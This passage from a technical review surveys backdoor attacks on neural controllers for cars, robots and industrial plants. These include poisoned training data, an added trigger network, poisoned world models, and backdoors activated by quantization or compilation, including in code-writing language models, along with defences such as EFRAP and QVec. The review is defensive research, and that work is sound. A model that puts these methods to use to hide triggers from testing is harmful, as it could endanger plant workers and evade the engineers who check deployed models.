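$$\Pr_{x \in R}\big[\|g(x)-a(x)\| > \varepsilon_1\big] < \delta_1 \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr_{x \notin R}\big[\|g(x)-f(x)\| > \varepsilon_2\big] < \delta_2,$$

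where $\varepsilon_1$, $\varepsilon_2$, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are all small. Inside $R$, the command almost always lands within $\varepsilon_1$ of what the attacker wants. Everywhere else, it almost always lands within $\varepsilon_2$ of what the honest controller would have done. If the attacker wants an acceleration of 0.66 m/s² and the tolerance is 0.1 (an invented figure), anything from 0.56 to 0.76 counts as a success.

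The trigger is a region of ordinary traffic states, and the car is in danger only when it drives into one.

In one test, the attacker drove the car in front and wanted the controlled car to rear-end it, because in many countries the driver behind is always at fault. When the attacker slowed to about 2.2 m/s, the controlled car was 2.17 metres behind and travelling at 3.99 m/s. It accelerated at 0.78 m/s² and crashed one second later. In the same situation, the unpoisoned controller braked at 2.98 m/s². The attack caused a crash in all 20 randomly generated traffic situations.

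The missing braking did more harm than the acceleration. The car was approaching the one ahead at about 1.8 m/s, so it would have closed the gap in about 1.2 seconds even without accelerating. In a two-lane version, the car accelerated at only 0.09 m/s² and still crashed. A backdoored controller can therefore cause harm by failing to act when it should, and a check for extreme commands would miss that.

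Without the trigger, the tampered controller earned an average reward of 468.2, about 0.2% less than the untampered controller's 469.2, though these averages cover runs with only three different starting times. Wang and colleagues also tried two standard detection methods, but neither could separate the 800 poisoned samples from the genuine ones.

The paper doesn't discuss one weakness of the trigger. The trigger is a state in which any decent controller must brake, so an engineer who tests sudden braking by the car ahead, at many speeds and distances, has a fair chance of setting it off. The trigger region also isn't tiny, since the readings in the two-lane crash were 15 to 24% below the values at its centre.

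#### Good performance and broken safety limits

Reward can also be misleading when the trigger is present. In *PNAct*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked simulated agents that learn from two scores, a reward for reaching a goal and a cost for entering hazardous areas. The average cost must stay below 25. The trigger was a particular arrangement of five vases in the agent's surroundings.

In one configuration, the trigger raised the average cost from 22.6 to 45.9, well over the limit. The reward also rose, from 15.9 to 21.7, as one would expect when an agent no longer has to go around the hazards. An untampered controller's cost stayed at about 26 with either arrangement of vases, so the arrangement itself was not more dangerous. Costs varied widely between episodes, so an observer could not have inferred much from one bad episode.

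Plants tend to monitor reward-like figures, such as the steam saved by Yokogawa's controller. Someone who watched only those figures would think the triggered controller was performing well.

### A second network beside a robot's controller

In *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (February 2026), Farbod Younesi, Walter Lucia and Amr Youssef leave the trained controller unchanged and add another network alongside it. They simulate a two-wheeled robot that checks stock in a shop and regularly returns to a charging station.

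The main network takes five numbers (the robot's two position coordinates, its heading and the two coordinates of its destination) and outputs two wheel speeds. It has three hidden layers of 128, 256 and 256 units. It learned from about 100,000 recorded steps to imitate a short hand-written control formula. Without a backdoor, the network followed the test route almost as accurately as the formula. Its accumulated position error was 57.84, about 5.5% more than the formula's 54.82.

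The added network receives the same five numbers, passes them through two layers of 64 units, and outputs a single multiplier $m$. The robot's wheels then receive

$$\omega_l' = m\,\omega_l, \qquad \omega_r' = m\,\omega_r,$$

where $\omega_l$ and $\omega_r$ are the left and right wheel speeds from the main network. With $m = 1$ nothing changes. The layer sizes imply about 4,600 weights and biases for the added network, compared with about 100,000 for the main one.

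The researchers trained the added network to output 1 everywhere except in a square of 20 by 20 cm centred on the charging station. They made two versions:

- With $m = 0$ in the square, the robot stopped about 9 cm from the charging point, which looks like an ordinary breakdown.
- With $m = 10$, the wheel speeds shot up as the robot reached the station, which could cause a collision.

Younesi and colleagues measured how well the network confined its malicious behaviour to the square by averaging the distance of $m$ from 1 and dividing by the range of $m$ in training. The stopping version scored 0.901 inside the square and 0.011 outside it, and the surging version scored 0.925 inside and 0.034 outside. They interpreted both results as a strong separation between normal and malicious behaviour.

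That is fair for the stopping version. But in the surging version $m$ ranges from 1 to 10, so a score of 0.034 means $m$ was off by about 0.3 on average outside the square, and the wheel speeds by about 30%. Most of this error is probably near the square's edge, because a smooth network can't jump from 1 to 10 at a line and the plotted multiplier stays near 1 for most of the route. The paper doesn't report the tracking error with the added network attached but dormant, which would settle the question.

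The choice of square is also odd, because the robot enters it every time it recharges. The researchers want the backdoor to go unnoticed in routine testing, but any test that includes docking would activate it. They describe narrower triggers that also depend on the robot's heading or destination, but they don't test any.

The attacker inserts the extra network at deployment, through a compromised supplier or software update, and leaves the original training data and weights unchanged. Screening the plant's training data would therefore not detect this backdoor, but comparing the installed model with the approved copy would. That comparison would not work in the traffic example, because the approved copy already contains the backdoor.

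### Why not edit the control logic?

Someone who can insert a network into a controller's software can probably change the rest of the software too. An ordinary rule that stops the wheels inside the square would have the same effect without any training.

Attackers have long been able to plant ladder logic bombs in PLCs. These are pieces of malicious control logic that can wait for a trigger signal and then, for example, replace true sensor readings with false ones. In *On Ladder Logic Bombs in Industrial Control Systems*, Govil, Agrawal and Tippenhauer (2017) demonstrated them on real PLCs in their laboratory. The name comes from ladder logic, the most popular of the IEC 61131-3 programming languages.

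Younesi and colleagues anticipate the objection and reply that a rule is easier to find in a code audit because its malicious logic is explicit, while their network looks like a harmless module.

According to *Vulnerabilities and Attacks Against Industrial Control Systems and Critical Infrastructures* (2021), an experienced engineer may be able to spot malicious blocks by reading a small program. An attacker can make this harder by hiding the blocks inside a user-defined instruction.

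In *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+*, Dantas (2026) used a formal checker, which analyzes mathematically what a program can do instead of running it on examples. On a collection of programs based on the SWaT water plant, the checker found 149 of 150 logic bombs with no false alarms and identified the trigger for each one it found.

The checker's detection rate fell to 49% on a later version of the collection, which added a harder, nonlinear kind of bomb, because the solver ran out of time. Dantas also found that earlier checkers for ladder programs discarded the contents of function blocks, where the malicious logic was, so they could not distinguish clean programs from tampered ones.

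The reply is right about rules, at least where a plant uses a good checker, but it is weaker about networks. Nobody can read the trigger from the 4,600 numbers in the added network, but the network's presence is visible in the model's structure. The approved design is a single chain of layers, while the tampered one has a side branch whose output multiplies both wheel commands. An engineer who compares the two structures can reject the model without knowing what the branch does.

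Reviewers might not notice a backdoor without such a comparison. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), 14 reviewers received the code of two models that process images and text, each in a clean and a backdoored version. Before they knew the study's purpose, 8 preferred the backdoored version of one model and 10 preferred the backdoored version of the other. After a warning that a backdoor might be present, one reviewer found it in one of the models, and several others flagged harmless parts. Reviewers would probably do better with a four-layer robot controller, which is far simpler than these models, but a program that compares layer lists is likely to be more reliable than a careful reader.

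Retraining may not remove a backdoor if nobody checks the network's structure. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) built backdoors into a network's design rather than its weights, and these can survive retraining from scratch. The robot's trigger is in the added network's weights, so retraining everything from scratch would presumably erase it, but retraining only the main controller would leave it in place.

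Differences in access answer the objection better than the argument about audits does. A contractor who labels data or trains a model may have no way to write to the PLC's program. Beckhoff's customers can replace a model without recompiling that program, so a plant that strictly controls changes to its code may not apply the same controls to its models. The objection still holds for attackers who can already write to the program, like those in the August 2026 advisory.

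### When the attacker controls only some of the inputs

A trigger made of sensor readings works only if the attacker can produce those readings. In the traffic example, the attacker drove the car in front and could set its speed directly. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested a case less convenient for the attacker on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot common in research.

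The robot's controller combines a camera image with 36 distance readings from a laser scanner. The attacker can lay a printed patch on the floor for the camera to see but can't affect the laser readings, which change as the robot moves. The researchers trained the controllers in simulation with 5% of the training steps poisoned, then ran them on the physical robot. They compared their method with the earlier attacks TrojDRL, BadRL and SleeperNets.

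| Controller | Reached the goal, no patch | Did what the attacker wanted, patch present |
|---|---|---|
| Untampered | 91.1% | – |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| New method, one fixed patch | 86.0% | 43.4% |
| New method, varied patches | 89.1% | 83.5% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the poor results of the earlier attacks to the laser readings. The same patch appears with different distance readings each time, so the full input rarely matches the controller's training inputs. Their method trains the controller on a range of patches, which makes it less sensitive to the rest of the input.

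The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the laser's effect from other causes. A patch on the floor also looks different as the viewing angle and lighting change. When the researchers left out the training variations that imitate such changes, the success rate of their own attack dropped to 56.7%. Testing the same attacks on a camera-only controller would show how much of the difficulty comes from the laser.

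Raising the poisoning rate to 15% increased the attack success rate to 89.4%, but the robot then reached its goal in only 81.6% of runs without the patch, so a user would be more likely to notice a problem.

The water-network detector showed a similar pattern, in that an attacker who controlled one PLC could hide very little. A controller that draws on several independently protected signals is harder to trigger. The 83.5% rate shows that it can still be triggered, and an attacker who can try again may accept a much lower rate.

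#### A trigger in the machinery

An attacker may be able to trigger a backdoor without falsifying any sensor. In *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (Wei, Han and colleagues, 2025), the trigger is a small change in how the system responds to commands, for example because someone has slightly desynchronized a motor. The attacker decides when to apply the change while seeing only part of the system's state.

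They define a stealthy backdoor by two limits:

$$|P'(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)| \le d \quad \text{and} \quad V(\pi) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,V^*.$$

$P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the normal probability that the system moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ after command $a$, and $P'$ is that probability under the disturbance. $V(\pi)$ is the controller's score on the undisturbed system, and $V^*$ is the best possible score. A small $d$ makes the disturbance hard to tell from ordinary variation, and a small $\varepsilon$ means that the controller passes its tests. The attacker chooses and supplies a controller that would pass but that does what the attacker wants under the disturbance.

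Wei and colleagues demonstrate this only in a case study, but this kind of trigger suits an industrial plant better than a patch on the floor does, because worn pumps and sticking valves make slightly unusual responses common there.

### Poisoned world models

Some controllers use a world model, a trained network that predicts what will happen after each possible action. The controller can train inside the world model instead of on the real machine, or it can use the model at every step to compare possible plans and carry out the start of the best one. Process plants have used the second approach, called model predictive control, for decades, usually with conventional models.

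In *When the World Lies* (September 2026), Riaño, Abad and colleagues poisoned only the world model. The victim downloads this model, chooses a goal, and trains or runs a controller on clean data. The controller picks up the backdoor even though the victim never sees the trigger.

The trigger is a small patch in the camera image. When the patch appears, the model's internal representation of the situation shifts to a region the attacker has prepared. In the version of the attack for controllers that train inside the model, the model predicts bad results in that region for every action except the one the attacker wants. The controller picks that action because it has the best predicted result, as designed, without ever having been taught a rule that links the patch to the action.

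In a simulated walking task, the controller scored 961 without the patch and 42 with it. A controller trained on a clean world model scored 940 either way, so the patch alone was harmless. The attack also worked when the victim trained the same simulated body to run instead of walk, with the patch cutting its score from 445 to 40. For controllers that plan at every step, the patch reduced the success rate in an object-pushing task from 82% to 1.3%. In the tests where the patch appeared partway through, normal behaviour returned once it was gone.

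#### What the usual checks showed

A careful user would test the downloaded model on clean data before relying on it, checking things such as how well it reconstructs images and predicts the next step. The researchers ran such checks on four poisoned and seven clean models. Three of the poisoned models were within the normal range for clean models on every measure, and the fourth clearly stood out.

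Four models is a small sample, but the poisoned ones tended to be slightly worse, with a median reconstruction error of 1.03 thousandths compared with 0.87 for the clean models. A user who downloaded a single model probably wouldn't become suspicious, though someone who could compare it with several clean models of the same design might.

The poisoning sometimes hurt performance on ordinary inputs. A four-legged walker scored 519 without the trigger, while one trained on a clean model scored 697. In another case, when the trigger changed the image too slightly for the model to distinguish reliably, success on ordinary inputs averaged 45% in one task, compared with 81% for the clean model, and varied enormously between runs. A trigger hidden in the noise of a plant's sensors might cause the same problem.

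Retraining on clean data gave little protection. After moderate retraining, the walking controller scored 946 without the patch and 24 with it. Much more aggressive retraining removed the backdoor, but the score then fell to between 640 and 670 with or without the patch. A system that detects the trigger during operation also needs a safe fallback command, because the controller has to send some command at every step.

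A supplier's simulator carries a related risk, especially if it is a learned model rather than a set of physical equations that an engineer can read.

### How far cars and robots stand in for a plant

The evidence comes from robots and vehicles because those are the systems researchers have studied. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey that draws on more than 500 papers, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) list backdoors among the threats to both planning and action. In introducing the subject, they name the fields of transport, healthcare, and industrial or assistive robotics.

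The traffic controller is the closest match to a PLC-run process. It takes in a few numbers and puts out a continuous command, as a tank or heater controller does, and the method used to poison it is not specific to cars. Its failure to brake is comparable to a pump that keeps running when the tank is full. The camera patches are a weaker match because most process controllers read numbers from instruments.

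Speed is the biggest difference. The car crashed within a second, but a large tank or a distillation column can take minutes or hours to reach a dangerous state. One wrong command would hardly matter, so the backdoor has to stay active over many scan cycles. As the process responds, its readings may drift out of the trigger region. The controller would then return to normal and might correct the damage. The car and the robot didn't have this problem because the car's gap kept shrinking until the crash and the robot stayed in its square once it stopped. A slow process also gives operators and safety interlocks time to step in.

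Real motors and valves also have maximum outputs, and a PLC program can set lower limits. The simulated robot has no stated top speed, so its wheels followed a tenfold command. The result with $m = 0$ applies better to real hardware, because an upper limit doesn't prevent a command that is too small.

Without a good simulator, a plant is in one way an easier target than a car, because engineers are least likely to test the states in which a wrong command would do the most harm. They can drive a simulated car toward the vehicle in front thousands of times, but they won't overfill a real tank to see what the controller does.

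## Models that change behaviour when converted for the device

Converting a trained model to run on a device slightly changes the model's numbers or the order of its arithmetic. These changes have little effect on a model that hasn't been tampered with, but an attacker can build a model in which they activate a backdoor. Engineers who test only the original then approve the model and install the converted version without finding the backdoor, because its trigger has no effect before conversion.

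### Rounding the weights

Small devices have little memory. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists three microcontroller boards with between 340 kilobytes and 1 megabyte, compared with 8 gigabytes in a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. Training normally stores each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. Quantization usually replaces it with an 8-bit integer, which takes a quarter of the space. The 28,000 weights of the desalination detector would shrink from about 112 kilobytes to 28. Many microcontrollers also lack hardware for floating-point arithmetic but can handle 8-bit integers (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2021, *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*). An industrial PC running TwinCAT has much less need for quantization, so the problem mainly concerns smaller controllers and smart sensors.

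Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* covers the software formerly called TensorFlow Lite. It defines the value that a stored integer represents as

$$\text{real value} = (q - z) \times s,$$

where $q$ is the integer, $s$ is the step size and $z$ is the integer that stands for zero. For weights, $z$ is 0 and $q$ runs from −127 to 127. To convert a weight $w$, the tool therefore computes

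$$q = \text{clip}\big(\text{round}(w/s),\, -127,\, 127\big), \qquad \hat{w} = s\,q,$$

where "clip" moves any value outside the range to the nearest end, and $\hat{w}$ is the weight the device uses.

With a step size of 0.1, a weight of 0.149 is 1.49 steps, which rounds to 1, so the device uses 0.1. A weight of 0.151 is 1.51 steps, which rounds to 2, so the device uses 0.2. Rounding increases the difference between the two weights fiftyfold, from 0.002 to 0.1.

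Rounding to the nearest step moves a weight by at most half a step. In a model that hasn't been tampered with, these errors go in both directions and largely cancel, but an attacker can choose weights so that the errors add up. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies 100 inputs, all equal to 1, by 100 weights and adds the results. With a step of 0.1, random rounding errors would typically shift the total by about 0.3. But if all the weights are 0.16, each rounds up to 0.2 and the total rises from 16 to 20.

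Storing weights in fewer bits makes the rounding steps larger, which gives an attacker more room to make the model behave differently after conversion. If the largest weight is 1.27, the step is 0.01 in an 8-bit format and about 0.18 in a 4-bit format that runs from −7 to 7.

### Backdoors that rounding activates

Many full-precision models round to the same converted model. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, every weight between 0.15 and 0.25 becomes 0.2. An attacker can therefore start from a model with a working backdoor and retrain the full-precision weights until the trigger has no effect, while keeping each weight in the range that rounds to its backdoored value. Converting the model then restores the backdoor. Ma and colleagues used a similar two-stage training method.

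In the notation used earlier, let $g$ be the tampered full-precision model and $g_Q$ the converted one. The attacker wants

$$g(x)=y, \quad g(T(x))=y, \quad g_Q(x)=y, \quad g_Q(T(x))=a.$$

Only the fourth answer is wrong, and nobody who tests the full-precision model will see it, even if they happen to use the trigger.

Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues demonstrated such attacks in *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021). They first checked whether the effect arises by accident. They put ordinary backdoors into 40 image classifiers, and quantization changed the attack success rate by only about 9.6% on average. They had to train for a large change, so they added a term to the training objective that rewarded a difference between the full-precision model and its rounded versions.

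One of their attacks needed no trigger. A MobileNetV2, a compact network often used on phones, correctly classified 95.6% of the images in one category before 8-bit conversion and none of them afterwards. Its accuracy on the other categories stayed at about 91%. An alarm model with the same defect could miss one kind of fault entirely, even if nobody tampered with its inputs. Ordinary tests would reveal this only if somebody ran them on the converted model and checked the results for each kind of fault separately.

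Ma and colleagues showed that the official TensorFlow Lite converter could activate a backdoor. They used three common image networks and three datasets (handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs). The trigger had no effect on the full-precision models, and four well-known backdoor detectors found nothing in them. After a standard 8-bit conversion, the attack success rate was close to 100%. Two of the detectors also failed on the converted models. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) examines this weakness more widely.

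The researchers reported the attack to Google's TensorFlow Lite team, who confirmed that changing the tool would not fix it, because the cause lies in post-training quantization in general.

Retraining a model before conversion may not remove a backdoor. Hong and colleagues found that retraining the whole network on clean data removed their backdoor, but retraining only the last layer did not remove the effects of their attacks. In *Nearest is Not Dearest*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2024) retrained models carrying each of the 2021 backdoors on a small clean dataset. At 8 bits, the attack success rate fell from 99% to 3% for Hong and colleagues' method but stayed at 99% for Ma and colleagues' method.

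The same weakness has since appeared in language models, where quantization alone can trigger a backdoor. In the attacks that *ReQOR* (2026) defends against, the model misbehaves as soon as a user quantizes it, without any special input. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, tested a small code-writing model with such a backdoor. The share of its output that was secure code fell from 49% at full precision to 2.7% after 8-bit conversion. This matters to plants that run a compressed code-writing model on their own computers.

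### A backdoor made only by rounding

The attacks above all tamper with training. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes QuRA, an attack that changes the conversion tool instead. QuRA starts with a clean model and adds the backdoor by choosing which weights to round up and which to round down.

The formula for conversion can be rewritten to show that choice:

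$$\hat{w} = s\,\big(\lfloor w/s \rfloor + r\big), \qquad r \in \{0, 1\},$$

where $\lfloor w/s \rfloor$ is the number of steps rounded down. Ordinary rounding sets $r$ to whichever value gives the closer result. Some honest tools choose $r$ differently to preserve the model's accuracy, so a tool that doesn't always round to the nearest step is not suspicious in itself. QuRA chooses many of the values to strengthen the response to a trigger and uses the rest to protect accuracy. It needs only the small set of unlabelled examples that users normally give such tools for calibration.

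| Network (small photographs, 10 classes) | Format | Accuracy, honest rounding | Accuracy, QuRA | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4-bit | 91.6% | 91.4% | 87.8% |
| VGG-16 | 4-bit | 90.3% | 89.7% | 99.9% |
| ViT | 4-bit | 96.4% | 97.3% | 100.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 8-bit | 92.1% | 88.9% | 35.1% |
| VGG-16 | 8-bit | 91.1% | 90.5% | 61.3% |
| ViT | 8-bit | 97.5% | 97.2% | 99.2% |

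The 8-bit results for ResNet-18 and VGG-16 are weaker because conversion can change each weight less. On a harder task with 200 classes, the attack's success rate reached 95% on an 8-bit ResNet-18, but accuracy fell from 53% to 20%, which an acceptance test would catch. ViT, a transformer, was vulnerable at both sizes. So 8-bit conversion gives convolutional networks some protection against this attack, but it is not a general defence.

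### Backdoors that an honest compiler activates

Besides quantization, conversion can include a deep-learning compiler, which translates a model into fast machine code for a particular chip. The compiler merges operations and changes their order, which would not affect the results in exact arithmetic.

Computers round the results of floating-point arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it stores as 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it stores as 101. Real 32-bit numbers keep about seven digits, so the discrepancies are far smaller, but they arise in the same way. A network adds up long lists of products, and the compiled version may add them in a different order from the original program.

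Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, first measured the effect on ordinary models. They ran 100 random inputs through models before and after compilation. The outputs always differed slightly, typically by less than a millionth, but the models always chose the same label. The researchers distinguish three standards that a compiler could meet. Write $M(x)$ for the original model's scores on input $x$ and $C(x)$ for the compiled model's:

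- *Semantic equivalence* means that $M(x) = C(x)$ for every possible input.
- *Decision equivalence* means that the highest score belongs to the same label for every possible input.
- *Observable decision equivalence* means that the labels match on the inputs somebody has tried.

The compilers met only the third. Nobody can check the second by trying every input, and the attack exploits that gap.

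Many units in a network output zero until their input passes a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.7000002, and a triggered input gives such a unit the value 0.7000001 in the original model and 0.7000003 in the compiled one. The unit stays off in the original and turns on after compilation. The attacker trains the later layers to choose the wrong label whenever that unit is on. Ordinary inputs stay below the cut-off in both versions.

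Chen, Peng and colleagues tested the attack on six image classifiers with three unmodified compilers (PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime), each on a CPU and a GPU. Before compilation, triggered inputs received the attacker's label no more often than by chance, which is about 10% of the time with ten classes. Four detectors scored these uncompiled models much like clean ones, but scored a conventional backdoor as clearly more suspicious. After compilation, the attack success rate was at least 99.8% in 32 of the 36 combinations of model, compiler and processor. It was about 97% in the other four, which all involved the same network. The paper's abstract rounds the success rate to 100%.

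The researchers also made a backdoor specific to one compiler and chip. It worked 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a graphics processor, but its success rate stayed at chance level in the other five settings. A plant that tests a desktop build of a model and then recompiles the model for the controller could therefore miss a backdoor that works only in the controller build.

Integer models may be harder to attack this way. Adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order, so a network that works entirely in 8-bit integers should give the attack little to exploit. But the study tested only floating-point models. Two integer versions of a model can also differ, because Google accepts that hardware makers may depart slightly from its specification. Rebuilding a network in Structured Text, as ICSML does, could also change the order of its sums. Nobody seems to have tested whether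 an attacker could exploit that.

#### Popular models with "natural triggers"

The researchers then looked for similar effects in models they had not tampered with. They compiled the 100 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. For 31 of them, they found a pattern that reliably made the compiled model choose a different label from the original.

These "natural triggers" are much weaker than planted backdoors. To find them, the researchers searched for images on which a model's two highest scores were almost tied, so that a tiny numerical difference could change the label. They then replaced as many pixels as they could with random values while keeping the label change at least 80% of the time. The remaining patterns were fairly large, and the method doesn't let an attacker choose the resulting label. In a plant, the nearest equivalent would be an anomaly score so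 close to the alarm threshold that the original model raises an alarm and the compiled one doesn't. Because compiled versions of untampered models can disagree with the originals, one disagreement does not prove tampering.

### What the attacker must control

Most of the attacks in this section require more than tampering with training data.

| Attack | The attacker must control | The attacker can leave alone |
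|---|---|---|
| Pure data poisoning | Some of the training data | The training program and the conversion |
| Backdoor activated by quantization | The training process, including its objective | The conversion tool |
| QuRA | The rounding code in the conversion tool | The training data and training process |
| Backdoor activated by compilation | The training process | The compiler |

As with other backdoors, the attacker must also get any trigger into the model's inputs. The two training-time attacks work best when the attacker knows how the victim will convert the model, which is often easy to guess because only a few formats and compilers are common.

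An employee who can edit a plant's sensor logs would therefore struggle to carry out the attacks on TensorFlow Lite or the compilers. A supplier who delivers a finished model could carry out either. However, Hong and colleagues also planted their backdoor in simulated federated learning, where several parties train one model together, and only some of the parties were malicious. Control of the data alone may sometimes be enough, since Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper called *Data Poisoning Quantization Backdoor Attack*.

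### Changing the rounding

If a backdoor depends on how the weights are rounded, rounding some of them differently may break it. Li and colleagues based a defence called EFRAP on this idea. It tends to reverse the rounding of weights with large rounding errors, while keeping each layer's output close to that of the full-precision model on a small set of clean examples, which need no labels.

The weights from the earlier example show why it starts with large errors. Rounding 0.151 up to 0.2 moves it by 0.049, and rounding it down moves it by 0.051, so the reversal adds only 0.002 to the error. Rounding 0.199 down instead of up would move it by 0.099 instead of 0.001. An attacker also gets the most change from rounding weights near the midpoint between two steps, so the weights that matter most to the backdoor are often the ones whose rounding can be reversed with the least added error.

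The results on small photographs were good:

| Network and format | Attack | Attack success rate, ordinary rounding | Attack success rate, EFRAP | Accuracy, ordinary rounding | Accuracy, EFRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 8-bit | Hong and colleagues | 99.2% | 1.0% | 91.7% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-18, 8-bit | Ma and colleagues | 99.1% | 2.4% | 85.2% | 86.5% |
| ResNet-18, 4-bit | Ma and colleagues | 96.7% | 2.3% | 81.3% | 85.2% |
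| MobileNetV2, 4-bit | Hong and colleagues | 99.9% | 1.5% | 79.8% | 87.6% |

Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the defence and trained the backdoor to survive reversed rounding. The backdoor worked 98.6% of the time when they reversed the rounding of every weight, but only 1.7% of the time against EFRAP, which reverses it selectively. Li and colleagues built the defence themselves and tried only this one attack on it, so a determined attacker might do better.

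Yang and colleagues retested EFRAP in 2026 and found that it usually worked but sometimes left a backdoor partly active. In the two worst cases, Hong and colleagues' attack still succeeded 47% of the time on an 8-bit VGG13 network, and another attack succeeded 39% of the time on a 4-bit MobileNetV2 trained to sort images into 200 classes. The researchers' own method, QVec, cut the first figure to below 1% and the second to between 2 and 13%, depending on its settings. It calculates how far rounding moves each weight, shifts the original weights in the opposite direction, and rounds again:

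$$W' = W - \alpha\,\big(Q(W) - W\big),$$

where $W$ stands for the original weights, $Q(W)$ for the rounded ones and $\alpha$ for the strength of the correction. In the example, 0.151 rounds to 0.2, a move of 0.049. With $\alpha = 1$, the corrected weight is 0.102, which rounds to 0.1. QVec therefore also reverses the rounding of weights with large errors, by a simpler route.

It did worse than EFRAP on a 4-bit MobileNetV2 trained on an easier task with ten classes, leaving attack success rates of 9 to 18%, compared with 1 to 5% for EFRAP. The published procedure also chooses $\alpha$ by taking, from the values that preserve accuracy, the one with the lowest attack success rate. A plant that doesn't know the trigger can't measure that rate and would have to choose by accuracy alone, so its results could be worse than the published ones. *ReQOR* is stricter and more realistic, because it requires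 the defender to choose every setting without seeing whether the attack succeeds.

Adding random noise to the weights before rounding is even simpler. Ma and colleagues recommended it, but it was unreliable in Yang and colleagues' tests. It cut one attack's success rate on a ResNet-18 to 5% at 8 bits but left it at 99% at 4 bits.

#### Quantizing in-house

A plant can also convert the model itself, which keeps an outside conversion service from using an attack like QuRA if the plant's own tool is sound. Chen, Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker could tamper with an open-source library or publish a malicious package under a similar name.

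In-house conversion does not protect against a backdoor that a supplier has trained into the model, because the plant's engineers activate it themselves by converting the model, even with an uncompromised tool and standard settings. They would need to use a defence such as EFRAP during conversion, or train the model themselves. EFRAP can't help if the attacker controls the conversion tool. Converting in-house does mean the plant has the full-precision original, which it needs to compare the model before and after conversion.

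### Comparing the source model with the deployed one

These backdoors are active in only one version of the model, so comparing the original with the converted version seems an obvious test. How much engineers find depends on what they compare.

The simplest comparison is to run the same inputs through the model before and after compilation. On ordinary test images, the two versions gave the same label 99.91 to 100% of the time for Chen, Peng and colleagues' tampered models, and 99.94 to 100% of the time for clean models. An engineer would have no reason to reject the tampered models based on these figures, because none of the images contained the trigger.

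Recorded plant data has the same limitation. Suppose that a backdoor, like the one planted in the water-network detector, responds to a pump combination that the plant never uses. Engineers could replay any amount of data from normal operation through both versions without finding a difference.

Requiring identical outputs isn't practical either, because ordinary conversion also changes them. Google offers hardware makers a set of tests with tolerances for each operation, but says it cannot give hard guarantees. An engineer must therefore allow some difference, and a backdoor that has no effect on the test inputs will stay within any reasonable tolerance.

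Unlike an ordinary accuracy test, the comparison doesn't require knowing the right answer, so engineers can use artificial inputs, including states that the plant has never been in and could not safely enter. The water network's 12 actuators have only 4,096 on/off combinations. Pairing each with 1,000 recorded sets of sensor readings would give about 4.1 million inputs, which an ordinary computer could run through a small model. This would probably expose a conversion-activated backdoor triggered by a combination of actuator states, but could easily miss one that depended on precise sensor values. It would not reveal an ordinary backdoor, because both versions would contain it and produce the same output.

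Some backdoors appear only when the model is built with one particular compiler, so the version tested must be the one that goes into the controller, built with the same compiler and settings for the same chip.

Comparing weights is more useful against a tampered conversion tool. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest checking whether the original and converted weights differ by more than rounding should produce. With a step of 0.1, an untampered tool that rounds to the nearest step never moves a weight by more than 0.05. If 0.149 has become 0.2, it has moved by 0.051, so the tool rounded it the wrong way. A plant that has the original model and the step sizes can check every weight this way without knowing the trigger. However, some untampered tools choose their rounding to preserve accuracy and move some weights further, so a larger difference doesn't prove tampering. The check also can't detect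 a backdoor that was trained into the model, because every weight has rounded correctly.

For trained-in backdoors, comparing the internal activity of the original and converted networks may reveal more than comparing their outputs. *Purifying Quantization-conditioned Backdoors via Layer-wise Activation Correction with Distribution Approximation* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024), by the EFRAP researchers and others, reports that quantization shifts the activity of backdoor-related units even on clean inputs, though more on triggered ones. Its method repairs converted models by bringing each layer's activity back towards that of the original. An engineer could treat the same shift as a warning sign, but would need to convert several similar models without backdoors to learn how much shift is normal.

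### How far the evidence reaches small controllers

Most of these experiments used image classifiers, and the rest used text models. None used plant data or a model that outputs a continuous command. MobileNetV2 is the closest to a small-device network, but it has millions of weights, far more than the desalination detector. ResNet-18 has about 11 million, so even at one byte per weight it would not fit in the 1 to 2 megabytes of storage on the microcontroller boards that Huckelberry and colleagues list. They counted about 347 publications on machine learning for such devices from 2015 to 2023, of which only nine dealt with security. They list as open questions whether a backdoor designed for one compression method survives another, and whether defences can run on the devices themselves.

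Attackers probably have less room to exploit rounding in smaller networks, and engineers can roughly calculate the limit. The small autoencoder described earlier feeds 80 inputs, each scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, into every unit of its first layer. Suppose its largest weight is 1.27, so that the 8-bit step is 0.01. Rounding then moves each weight by at most 0.005, which can shift the sum in one of those units by at most 80 × 0.005 × 0.5 = 0.2. This shift is small, although later layers could amplify it. With 4-bit weights, the limit is about 3.6.

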